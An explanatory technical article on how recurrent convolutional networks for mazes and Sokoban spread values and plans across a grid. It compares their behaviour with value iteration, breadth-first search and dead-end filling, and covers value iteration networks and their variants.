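# Value-propagation and plan-propagation patterns in recurrent maze and Sokoban networks

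## Mazes, Sokoban and the algorithms that spread values across a grid

Value propagation and plan propagation are patterns of activity inside some neural networks that work on grids. A signal starts at one or a few squares, such as the goal of a maze, and each repetition of the same computation spreads it to neighbouring squares. In value propagation, the signal is a number that measures how good it is to be at a square. In plan propagation, the signal marks a move that will happen from that square later, such as a box moving right.

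The best-studied cases are networks that solve pictures of mazes and networks that play Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Most of them were designed without a built-in planning procedure, so any procedure they follow was learned in training. Yet the way values spread across the grid looks a good deal like value iteration, a textbook planning method that repeatedly recomputes the value of every position from the values of the positions one move away. Researchers have tried to find out whether the networks actually use value iteration by timing them, reading their internal activity and altering it.

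### The maze task

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the maze task in roughly the form that later work kept. A network receives a colour image of a maze with black walls, white passages and two coloured squares marking the start and the goal. It must return an image of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel on the shortest path from start to goal and a 0 everywhere else. The network outputs the whole path instead of moving an agent through the maze. A maze counts as solved only if every pixel is correct.

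In *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) make such mazes with a randomised search that joins all the points of a square grid without closing a loop. Points and joins become white cells and missing joins become black ones, so a 3×3 grid of points gives a 5×5 maze. Two random points become the ends. Because there are no loops, exactly one path connects them, and the program that produces the correct answers finds it by breadth-first search (explained below).

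The two ends are also interchangeable, because swapping their colours doesn't change the correct answer. So nothing in the task favours spreading a signal from the goal rather than from the other end.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained networks on small mazes, then tested them on larger ones while letting them repeat their computation more times. A network that had only memorised what small mazes look like should do badly on the larger ones. Some networks did well enough to suggest that they had learned a general procedure, which raised the question of what that procedure was.

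### Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent walks over floor squares between walls and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost, perhaps many moves before the loss becomes obvious. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the game as PSPACE-complete, which means its general form is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

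The standard Sokoban setting for networks comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.01 for every step. A 40-step solution that never pushes a box off a target is thus worth 4 + 10 − 0.4 = 13.6. Episodes last at most 120 steps.

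They trained the agent by model-free reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives rewards like these, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. A model-based agent also has a component that predicts what the game will look like after a move, and usually a search procedure that uses those predictions to look ahead. A model-free agent is built with neither. Its network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move, plus an estimate of the reward still to come. That estimate is one number for the whole board, so it isn't evidence that the network keeps a value for each square.

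Whether an agent of this kind can plan depends partly on how planning is defined. Guez and colleagues judged it by behaviour, asking whether the agent handles new levels, learns from modest amounts of data and does better with more time to compute. Bush and colleagues set a stricter test of what happens inside the network. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

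### Convolutions, channels and recurrence

The networks for both tasks are convolutional, so they hold their input and intermediate results as stacks of grids. Each grid is called a channel and has one number per square. A colour image, for example, has three channels, for red, green and blue. Channels further inside the network have no meaning assigned in advance, though training may give them one.

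A convolution computes a new channel from the existing ones. For each square, it takes the numbers in a small window around that square, often 3×3, in every channel. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The set of weights is called the kernel, and the same kernel is used for every square. A kernel with a weight of 1 for the left-hand neighbour in one channel and 0 for everything else copies that channel's pattern one square to the right. Applying it again moves the pattern another square.

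A recurrent network likewise runs the same block of layers, with the same weights, over and over, feeding the result of each pass into the next. Because each layer looks at only a small window of the grid, most information has to cross the grid in short hops, at a speed that depends on the architecture. In any such network that solves a maze, one would expect something close to a wavefront, which is a moving boundary between the squares a signal has reached and those it has not.

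### Value iteration on a small maze

Value iteration applies to any problem with a set of states, some actions available in each state, and a reward for each action. In a maze the state is simply the square one stands on. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, give the general formula, which allows an action to lead to several next states with different probabilities. In a maze a move has one certain result, and the formula shrinks to

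$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s') \,\right]$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the value of square $s$ after $k$ rounds, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ there, and $s'$ is the square where the action leads. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. To update a square, the algorithm adds the reward for each available move to the discounted value of the square that move leads to, then keeps the highest total. Updating one square this way is called a Bellman backup, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and updating every square once is called a sweep. With a discount below 1, the values settle with repeated sweeps, and the best move from any square is then the one with the highest total.

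A maze with ten open squares is enough to see it work. The sign # stands for a wall, and more wall surrounds the whole:

```
S a b x y
# # c # z
G e d # #
```

The path from the start S to the goal G runs through a, b, c, d and e and takes six moves. A side branch leaves the path at b and ends at z.

Let the move into G earn 1 and every other move 0, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. All values start at 0, and G keeps the value 0 throughout, because the game is over there. In the first sweep only e changes: its move into G gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. In the second, d can move to e, which now has the value 1, so d gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Square e has a choice between going to G for 1 and going back to d for nothing, and stays at 1. The rest follows in the same way, here with two decimals:

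| Sweep | e | d | c | b | a | x | S | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

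The front advances one square per sweep. At b it splits, with one part moving toward the start and the other along the side branch. The front reaches the start on sweep 6, because the start is six moves from the goal. An eighth sweep changes nothing. Because more distant squares take more sweeps to reach, Tamar and colleagues made the number of repetitions in their grid-world networks proportional to the size of the grid.

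In the finished table, squares on the side branch also have fairly high values. Finding the path still requires starting at S and moving each time to the neighbour with the highest value: a, then b, then c (0.81) rather than x (0.66). A network that solved mazes by value iteration would need some equivalent of this read-out, which may well spread across the grid as a separate wave.

### Distance to the goal and breadth-first search

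If the reward $r$ is instead −1 for every move and there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$), every square except G has the value −1 after the first sweep. After the second, e is still at −1 and all the others are at −2. After the third, e has −1, d has −2 and the rest have −3. By sweep 7 the values are the negatives of the distances to the goal: −1 for e, −2 for d, −3 for c, −4 for b, −5 for a and x, −6 for S and y, and −7 for z.

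The front moves at the same speed as before but looks different. In the discounted run, it was an edge between zeros and positive numbers. Here, the value of every square the front has not reached falls by one each sweep, then stops falling when the front arrives. Anyone searching a network's channels for a bright patch growing on a dark background would miss this version, although the calculation is the same. The final values also carry the same information as those in the discounted run, where a square at distance $d$ from the goal ended with $0.9^{d-1}$.

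Breadth-first search finds those distances more directly. It writes 0 on the goal, 1 on the goal's open neighbours, 2 on their unnumbered open neighbours, and so on until every open square has a number. It numbers each square once, whereas value iteration recomputes every square in every sweep. That extra work is useful in harder problems, where rewards are unequal or moves can go wrong. In a plain maze, where all steps count equally, value iteration finds nothing more than breadth-first search does.

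A convolutional network can also implement the search easily. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) built one by hand-setting the weights of a single convolutional layer that runs repeatedly. One channel holds a flood from the start and another holds a flood from the goal. An open square switches from 0 to 1 in a flood channel as soon as one of its neighbours has done so. A further channel, which they call age, counts the steps since either flood reached the square.

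On the maze above, the two floods would meet at c after three steps, half as many as a single flood needs to get from one end to the other. The path then grows outward from the meeting point. A square joins the path if a neighbour already belongs to it and the square's age is exactly one greater than that neighbour's. So b and d join from c, and a joins from b. Square x does not join, because the flood reached it after b.

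Without the age channel, the floods would spread across the maze in the same way, but every square would end up holding a 1. We could then tell only that all the squares are connected.

### Dead-end filling

Dead-end filling, an older pencil-and-paper way to solve a maze, uses no distances. The solver closes any open square that has only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats this until no such squares remain. Closing one square may turn the next into a dead end. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, a study of models that fill in the hidden parts of a text in any order, use this as a reference procedure. They explain that closing a dead end leaves the route from start to goal intact, because a path that entered it would have to turn back.

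In the ten-square maze, round 1 closes z. That leaves y with one open neighbour, so round 2 closes y. Round 3 closes x. The process then halts because b still has two open neighbours, a and c. The seven remaining squares, S, a, b, c, d, e and G, are the solution, so no read-out is needed.

Dead-end filling also spreads one square at a time, and a convolution can implement it just as easily, since the rule needs only a count of open neighbours. Value iteration reached the side branch in the order x, y, z, but dead-end filling clears it in the order z, y, x. It marks each square only as open or closed, so squares e and a end up with the same mark, although one is a single move from the goal and the other is five.

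The time value propagation takes also depends on the length of the main path, while the time dead-end filling takes depends on the length of the side branch. Adding a hundred squares to the main path between d and e increases the number of sweeps the value front needs to reach the start from six to 106, but dead-end filling still takes three rounds. Adding them to the side branch instead increases filling to 103 rounds, but the start still has its value after six sweeps.

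Loops separate them further. Open two more squares, p and q, so that the side branch runs round and rejoins the path at d:

```
S a b x y
# # c # z
G e d q p
```

Every square other than the start and the goal now has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling closes nothing and returns all twelve open squares, including the loop. Value iteration still works, with its front going round the loop in both directions and meeting itself at y. Because c is three moves from the goal and x is five, the path read off from S still turns down at b.

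Mazes like this one were absent from the original training data. In a loop-free maze, breadth-first search, dead-end filling and value iteration with a read-out all return the same path, so a network could match every training example with any of them. The training answers came from breadth-first search, but that is no reason to think the network learned it. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports a trained network that leaves loops in its answers, much as dead-end filling does.

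Sokoban also complicates the comparison because a state is a whole arrangement of the agent and the boxes, rather than a single square as in a maze. On an 8×8 floor without inner walls, four boxes can stand in 635,376 different ways, and the agent can take any of the 60 remaining squares, which makes about 38 million states. Strict value iteration keeps a number for each. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel as an array with the height and width of the game grid, so each channel has one number per square. That is enough to store a value for every state in a maze, but a few dozen channels hold far fewer than 38 million numbers. Whatever spreads over the board in a Sokoban network must therefore be more compact than the full table of values.

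A moving front alone is not enough to identify the algorithm a trained network is using. The network could be passing discounted values back from the goal, counting steps, flooding connected cells, closing dead ends, or doing something that none of these textbook procedures describes.

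## How convolution and recurrence limit and shape what spreads

A network's architecture limits how fast a front can cross the grid and how much information the front can carry, whatever algorithm the network has learned. The maze networks and the Sokoban agent's network both use convolution and recurrence, but they combine them differently.

### The repeated block of a maze network

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, built the network behind much of the evidence on mazes. Later work calls it DT-Net, after "deep thinking", the builders' term for networks that can run longer on harder problems. In its simplest form, such a network turns a maze image $x$ into an answer in three stages:

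$$f(x;m) = h(r^m(p(x)))$$

The first stage, $p$, is one convolution that turns the image's three colour channels into 128 channels. The second, $r$, is a block of four convolutions that the network applies $m$ times, once per iteration. The last, $h$, uses three convolutions to reduce the 128 channels to 32, then 8, then 2. The final two channels score each pixel for being on the path and for being off it.

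Most of the convolutions feed into a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The block also has skip connections, which add the input of a pair of layers to its output, so the pair only has to compute a change to the existing channels.

$h$ is outside the loop, so its output doesn't feed into later iterations. Researchers can therefore apply $h$ after any iteration to get a provisional answer.

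### Recall and the progressive loss

In this simple form, the network receives the maze only once, through $p$. After that, the 128 channels must preserve the position of every wall as well as whatever the network is computing. Bansal and colleagues found that such networks often lose a correct answer when run for too long, and called this failure overthinking.

Part of their remedy is a recall connection, which supplies the maze again at every iteration. It stacks the three colour channels on top of the 128 existing ones, and a fifth convolution turns the resulting 131 channels back into 128. If $\phi_k$ stands for the channels after iteration $k$, and $r$ now includes the fifth convolution, then

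$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]), \qquad \phi_0 = p(x)$$

With 3×3 kernels throughout and no constant terms, the layers described above have 783,504 weights in total, which matches the 0.78 million that Knutson and colleagues report for DT-Net.

Recall helps value iteration, flooding and dead-end filling equally, because all three depend on the walls in every round. The Bellman backups in value iteration also need the rewards in every sweep.

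One experiment shows how strongly the recall connection controls the channels. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on a 13×13 maze for 50 iterations, then replaced all the channels with those from a different maze. Networks without recall never recovered, but those with recall solved the original maze in 97% of cases, or 100% if trained with the progressive loss. This last group needed about 29 iterations on average, compared with 22 for an undisturbed maze.

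The progressive loss is the other part of the remedy. A loss is the measure of error that training reduces, here the average over all pixels of how little probability the network gave to the correct label. For each batch of 9×9 training mazes, with a maximum of $m = 30$ iterations, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number $n$ from 0 to 29, and a random number $k$ from 1 to $30 - n$.
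2. Run $n$ iterations and take the resulting channels as a given starting point. Training does not trace errors back through these iterations.
3. Run $k$ more iterations and compare the output with the correct answer. The error is the progressive loss.
4. Start again from the maze, run all 30 iterations, and compare that output with the correct answer too.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce a mixture of the two errors, $(1-\alpha)L_{30} + \alpha L_{\text{prog}}$.

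If $n$ is 12 and $k$ is 7, the network has to turn the state left by the first 12 iterations into the answer within another seven. Because $n$ changes from batch to batch, a computation that works only on a particular iteration, such as the fifth, would often come at the wrong time. This pushes the network towards a step that is useful at any iteration.

For mazes, the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.01, which left 99% of the weight on the ordinary 30-iteration error. The remaining 1% was enough to raise average accuracy on 59×59 mazes from 83% to 97%. Both errors measure only whether the output shows the correct path, so the channels can hold any intermediate values that lead to it.

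### The Sokoban agent's network

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design by Guez and colleagues. The two numbers in DRC(3,3) are the layer count and the number of ticks per game step. Much of the later analysis concerns one network from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), trained by closely following the original recipe. This network has 1.29 million weights and receives a 10×10 image with one pixel per square. Guez and colleagues had used 80×80 images of drawn tiles, which the first layers shrank to 10×10. Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3), whose internal grids are 8×8. DRC(3,3) therefore refers to several separately trained networks, and a detail found in one may be absent from another.

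The image first passes through an encoder of two 4×4 convolutions with no nonlinearity between them. The encoder's output, $e_t$, has 32 channels and goes to all three layers at every tick, so it serves the same purpose as recall in DT-Net.

Each layer is a convolutional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit that keeps a memory and multiplies it by numbers called gates, which control what enters, stays and leaves. In the convolutional version, every square has its own memory, and convolutions compute the gates. In their 2025 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues give the equations. For layer $d$ at tick $n$, and for each of the four letters $g = i, j, f, o$, the layer first computes

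$$z_g = W_{ge} * e_t + W_{g1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{g2} * h_d^{n-1} + b_g$$

The sign $*$ means convolution, and each $W$ is a set of learned 3×3 kernels. The three terms bring in the encoded board, the output of the layer below at the same tick, and the layer's own output from the previous tick. The layer then updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$:

$$i = \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)$$

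$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

$\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids square by square. The proposed new content is $i$, while $j$ sets how much of it enters the memory, $f$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and $o$ controls the output. The original design used $\sigma$ for $o$, which gave the output the same sign as the memory, but using $\tanh$ allows the sign to flip.

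The last line of equations combines each square's memory only with numbers on the same square, so it moves no information between squares. All local movement across the board happens in the convolutions inside $z_g$.

Within a tick, the three layers run in order, and the second and third each receive the output of the layer below. The first layer has no layer below it, so at the next tick it receives the third layer's latest output instead. The network runs three ticks before each move, which makes nine layer applications in a row. The layers' memories and outputs then carry over to the next game step, so a plan can keep growing while the agent moves.

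After the ninth application, a final pair of fully connected layers turns the third layer's output of 3,200 numbers into probabilities for the moves and an estimate of future reward. This head has separate weights for every square and contains about 0.8 million of the network's weights. It processes the whole board at once, but its output does not feed back into the recurrent layers.

One more connection does reach the whole board from inside the loop. Guez and colleagues call it pool-and-inject. For each channel of a layer's output, the network takes the largest value on the board and the average value. A matrix of learned weights turns these 64 numbers into 32, and every square receives the same 32 numbers as extra input at the next tick:

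$$s_d^n = W_{s}\,[\max(h_d^n),\ \operatorname{mean}(h_d^n)]$$

If a channel has a 1 on one square and 0 on the other 99, its maximum is 1 and its average is 0.01, wherever that square is. Pool-and-inject can therefore carry information to distant parts of the board about whether something is active and roughly how much of it there is, but not where it is. When Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good, so spreading information from square to square was evidently enough for the task.

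### How fast a signal can travel

After one 3×3 convolution, the number at a position depends only on inputs at most one position away, counting diagonals. Each additional 3×3 convolution extends this reach by one position, so $L$ convolutions in a row have a reach of $L$. The functions between the layers act on each position separately, so they don't extend the reach.

One iteration of DT-Net contains five convolutions, so it can carry information at most five pixels. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw each maze square as 2×2 pixels, so information travels at most two and a half squares per iteration. They also put a black border three pixels wide around the maze, so an $n \times n$ maze becomes an image with sides of $2n + 6$ pixels. A 33×33 maze, for example, becomes a 72×72 image.

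The stages outside the loop add four convolutions, one in $p$ and three in $h$. After $m$ iterations, an output pixel can depend on input up to $5m + 4$ pixels away. Bansal and colleagues count 10,004 layers for 2,000 iterations because the number of convolutions is also $5m + 4$.

Thirty iterations are ample for the training mazes. A 9×9 maze has 25 grid points joined by 24 links, so its longest possible path takes 48 moves, or 96 pixels. At full speed, a signal following the passages would need 19 iterations to travel that path, and two signals starting from opposite ends would meet sooner.

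The limit applies to straight-line distance, however, because walls do not block a convolution. If the start and the goal lie on opposite sides of one wall, a single iteration can carry a signal between them, even if the path is 40 squares long. If a front stays inside the passages, it is because the network has learned a rule that stops it at walls.

Some algorithms would also spread information more slowly than the convolutions allow. A Bellman backup takes a maximum over neighbours, and one convolution followed by a ReLU cannot compute the larger of two numbers exactly. Two such steps can, because $\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$. With this construction, exact value iteration would advance one position every two convolutions, while a simple flood can advance one position per convolution. A trained network might use a faster approximation, so a front moving at nearly one position per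 convolution would be only weak evidence against value propagation.

The DRC performs nine layer applications per game step, so information can spread at most nine squares in that time. The outer ring of a standard level is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 area. Squares in the same row or column of this area are at most seven apart, so one game step is enough for information to cross it in a straight line. A plan that winds around walls may need longer. Each thinking step, in which the agent receives the same observation again and its chosen move has no effect, adds another nine layer applications.

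The encoder's two convolutions and the gate kernel after them together cover a 9×9 area, so the first layer application already brings in information from about four squares away. Pool-and-inject carries information across any distance but doesn't preserve its location.

Measured plans stay within these bounds. On a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw planned moves extend seven to ten squares from the box and the target "within the first four steps". The caption of the image they refer to gives the moment as step 1, tick 0, counted from zero, which is the fourth tick, not the fourth game step. By then the layers have run 12 times, so the limit is 12 squares, leaving aside the encoder's head start, compared with 36 after four game steps. The plans therefore cover about 60% to 80% of the limit. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the network keeps similar channels in several layers,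 so a plan can advance by one square per layer instead of one per tick.

### One rule for every square

DT-Net shares its weights across pixels and iterations, so it always computes the new numbers at a pixel with the same function of the old numbers and maze colours within five pixels. This function can respond to a nearby image border, but otherwise it does not depend on the pixel's position. It also cannot behave differently on a particular iteration, such as the tenth, unless some channel encodes the iteration count, which the progressive loss discourages.

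The restriction imposed by convolution and recurrence is an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. It makes a local, repeatable step easier to express than a stored list of routes for particular layouts. A Bellman backup is a step of this kind, but so are flooding and closing dead ends.

The iteration limit also biases the network towards working on many squares at once. A local rule could, for example, move a single marker through the maze by following one wall. In a 9×9 maze, this can take more than 90 moves, or over 180 pixels, but 30 iterations cover at most 154 pixels. Fronts that explore every branch at the same time easily finish within the limit.

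The number of channels limits what a front can carry. A 9×9 maze has 25 grid points and 40 places between them where a link may be open or closed, so with 128 channels, every pixel could in principle hold a complete map. A 59×59 maze has 1,740 such places. To hold a complete map, each channel value would have to encode almost 14 yes-or-no facts, which training on small mazes is unlikely to produce. A network that solves the larger mazes probably passes along a summary instead, such as a distance, a value or a mark for "closed".

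The DRC shares its weights less strictly. Its kernels are the same at every square and every tick, but each of the three layers has its own set, so the network applies three rules in turn. An extra input channel marks the edge of the board with ones.

### A test with and without shared weights

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* tested this bias before recall and the progressive loss were introduced. It compared pairs of networks that were identical except that the recurrent one applied a single four-layer block repeatedly, while the feed-forward one used a stack of such blocks, each with its own weights. Both also had one layer before the blocks and three after, so a 44-layer network of either kind ran through ten blocks. The networks were trained on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested on 10,000 mazes of size 13×13.

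The table gives the average percentage of test mazes solved. The two right-hand columns are for dilated kernels, which have gaps between their nine weights and so cover a wider area without extra weights or layers.

| Layers | Recurrent | Feed-forward | Recurrent, dilated | Feed-forward, dilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7 | 7.9 | 33.6 | 19.7 |
| 24 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 40.5 | 21.6 |
| 28 | 20.0 | 14.7 | 33.9 | 24.2 |
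| 32 | – | – | 40.6 | 25.8 |
| 36 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 50.5 | 26.5 |
| 44 | 29.7 | 22.5 | – | – |

The speed limit helps explain the low scores. A 13×13 maze is 26 pixels wide, and 20 ordinary layers reach only 20 pixels, so some parts of the image cannot receive information from both ends of the path. The limit cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of network, because they have equal reach at equal depth. Dilation extended the reach of both, and the gap widened from 5 percentage points to 24 at 36 layers.

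Weight sharing made almost no difference on mazes of the size used in training. Networks with and without it solved more than 97% of new 9×9 mazes, and the two kinds did equally well on 13×13 mazes after training on that size. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* also reports almost equal scores for the two kinds at equal depth, for networks of 8 to 44 layers on each of three maze sizes. Sharing did improve how well the learned solution carried over to larger mazes.

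A recurrent network can also run for more iterations than it was trained with, whereas a feed-forward network has no further blocks to apply. Networks trained with 20 iterations, or 84 layers, solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%.

Using deeper feed-forward networks did not close the gap, at least on a simpler task in the same paper. For each position in a binary string, the networks had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. After training on 32-digit strings, feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers got at best 53% of 40-digit strings right. Recurrent networks with extra iterations got above 90% on longer strings. Repeating one learned step therefore seems to matter more than having many layers, although the paper did not test feed-forward networks this deep on mazes.

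The benefit of sharing weights is less clear in Sokoban. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with a network that repeats one layer nine times and a network that runs nine different layers once. All three apply nine layers per game step, so they have the same limit on how fast information can spread. The single repeated layer did worse than DRC(3,3). The nine different layers learned more slowly but eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). The test levels were the same size as the training levels, and the maze results would also predict little benefit from sharing in that case. Even the nine-layer network reused its weights at every game step.

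Convolution made a larger difference. An agent with ordinary LSTMs, which flatten the board into a list and have no kernels to share between squares, solved 74% of standard test levels after a billion steps of training, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%.

### What a moving front can show

Convolution limits how far information can spread at each step, so any network that gives the right answer in a large maze must show some kind of front, whichever algorithm it has learned. Seeing a front is therefore very weak evidence for one candidate algorithm over another.

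The argument is weaker for small grids. In a 24×24 training image, no two pixels are more than 23 rows or columns apart, so after four iterations every output pixel can depend on every input pixel. The wiring does not require a front after that, so a front that keeps moving along the passages for another ten iterations would be better evidence about the learned rule. In the DRC, pool-and-inject also lets some information reach every position at once.

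The architecture also does not determine which algorithm a network learns. When Knutson and colleagues retrained maze networks on data that included some mazes with loops, the networks became much better at solving such mazes, though their architecture and the maximum distance information could spread per iteration had not changed.

Even an untrained network with random weights would show something like a front. If one pixel of the maze changes colour, the region where the channels differ from their values for the original maze can grow by up to five pixels in every direction at each iteration. A front is therefore evidence of a particular algorithm only if it has features that random weights would not produce, such as stopping at walls or leaving values that decrease with distance from the goal.

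## Networks built to perform value iteration

Some researchers have built value iteration into a network. These networks are useful for comparison because their designers decided in advance which channels should hold rewards and which should hold values. Researchers can then check whether the channels still hold those quantities after training.

The first was the value iteration network, or VIN, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016. It receives a map of a grid with obstacles, a goal and the agent's position, and it outputs a probability for each move the agent could make next. The calculation has five steps:

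1. A small convolutional network turns the map into a grid of numbers $R$, the reward map.
2. One convolution reads the reward map and the current value map $V$, which starts at zero, and produces one channel $Q_a$ for each action $a$.
3. On every square, the network takes the largest number across these channels. The results form the new value map.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 $K$ times with the same weights.
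5. It picks out the action channels' numbers on the agent's own square, and a final layer turns them into probabilities.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta}\left[\, W^R_{a,\delta}\,R(s+\delta) + W^V_{a,\delta}\,V(s+\delta) \,\right], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \max_a Q_a(s)$$

where $\delta$ runs over the nine positions in a 3×3 window and the $W$s are learned weights.

With the right weights, the convolution and the maximum over channels perform a Bellman backup. Suppose the kernel for "move left" has a weight of 1 on the left-hand neighbour in the reward map, 0.9 on the left-hand neighbour in the value map, and 0 everywhere else. Its channel then holds the reward for entering the square on the left plus that square's discounted value. The maximum over channels is the maximum over actions, and each repetition is one sweep of value iteration. Tamar and colleagues used 10 repetitions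 for 8×8 maps and 20 for 16×16 maps in one set of experiments.

Training doesn't force the weights to take these values. In the main experiments, the network was trained only on examples of correct moves, but it still learned a reward map that was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. In the value map, values rose along routes around the obstacles and peaked at the goal. The network evidently used its built-in value iteration roughly as intended.

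In the original experiments, the VIN reached the goal on 99.6% of new 8×8 maps with randomly placed obstacles, 99.3% at 16×16 and 97% at 28×28. An ordinary convolutional network's success rate fell from 97.9% to 74.2% as the maps grew. A third network, also without a planning module, predicted single moves slightly better than the VIN on the largest maps (9% error against 11%) but completed only 76.6% of the routes. Tamar and colleagues attributed this to the VIN making its mistakes on moves that mattered less.

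Giving each repetition its own weights lowered success on 16×16 maps from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data. Sharing weights helped even on maps of the size used in training, unlike in the maze experiments with ordinary recurrent networks.

### What a trained VIN gets wrong

Exact value iteration includes only legal moves. A VIN uses the same kernels on every square, so its "move left" channel reads the square on the left even if that square is a wall. Tamar and colleagues noted this in a footnote and observed that the network compensated by penalizing obstacles in the reward map.

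The ten-square maze shows why penalties are a fragile substitute for walls:

```
S a b x y
# # c # z
G e d # #
```

A single wall square lies directly between S and G. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for entering an open square and $w$ for entering a wall, entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and there is no discount. The real path enters five open squares before G, for a total of 0.95, while the route through the wall is worth $1 - w$. The real path is therefore better if the wall penalty is above 0.05. If the path between d and e is a hundred squares longer, its total falls to −0.05 and the wall penalty has to exceed 1.05. A network that had learned a wall penalty of 0.5 in small mazes would then send the agent into the wall.

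A discount limits how much a long detour can lower the value of a path, so a large enough penalty would work in any maze of this kind. But training on small mazes doesn't push the network to learn a penalty that large.

The wall square also has its own value in a VIN. It is one move from G, so its value is 1, and that value propagates to S, less the penalty. The front in a VIN can therefore pass through walls.

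Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked in every state whether it scored all the legal moves higher than all the moves into walls. In 24.6% of states it did not. The network had therefore not learned to rule out moves into walls, although the agent would not necessarily hit a wall in those states, because the best legal move could still have the top score.

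Their VIN also got stuck at false peaks, which are squares other than the goal with a higher value than all their neighbours. An agent that reaches one stays there. Value iteration that has converged cannot produce a false peak in a maze where only the goal gives a reward. With a discount of 0.9, each square's value is 0.9 times that of its best neighbour, except beside the goal, so there is always a higher neighbour. A false peak is therefore a sign of an error, though the error could be in the reward map rather than the update rule.

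In a VIN those two are hard to separate. Ishida and Henriques point out that it has one set of kernels for rewards and another for values, so rewards and values can spread across the grid differently. Neither set has to represent probabilities. The action channels also need not correspond one to one with the agent's moves. They gave their VIN 40 action channels, although the agent in these mazes could only move in eight directions or choose "done".

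### Letting walls block the signal

In *Value Propagation Networks* (2018), Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues had already identified the problem with penalties and changed the update so that walls could block values. Their first design, VProp, uses the map to compute three numbers for each square: a reward for entering it, an amount subtracted for leaving it, and a propagation weight $p$ between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 lets neighbouring values through, and a weight near 0 blocks them.

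A VIN's rewards belong to squares, so an agent could in principle collect the goal's reward repeatedly by stepping out and back in. VProp has a separate penalty for leaving a square, so it can prevent this by making the penalty for leaving the goal as large as the reward for entering it.

However, VProp could still learn to represent walls by penalties, which fail on larger maps. The second design, MVProp, removes that option by passing on only positive rewards:

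$$v_k(s) = \max\Big( v_{k-1}(s),\; \max_{s'}\big[\, r(s) + p(s)\,(v_{k-1}(s') - r(s)) \,\big] \Big), \qquad v_0(s) = r(s)$$

Here $s'$ runs over the neighbours of $s$. In the ten-square maze, let $r$ be 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be 0.9 on open squares and 0 on walls. The formula then reduces to multiplying the best neighbour's value by 0.9. Square e gets 0.9, d gets 0.81, c gets 0.73, and so on back to S, which gets 0.53. These are the values from ordinary value iteration multiplied by 0.9, because G itself now has a value of 1. The wall between S and G stays at 0.

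The repeated part of MVProp has no learned weights. Training only determines how the network computes $r$ and $p$ from the map, so it can do little to change the algorithm.

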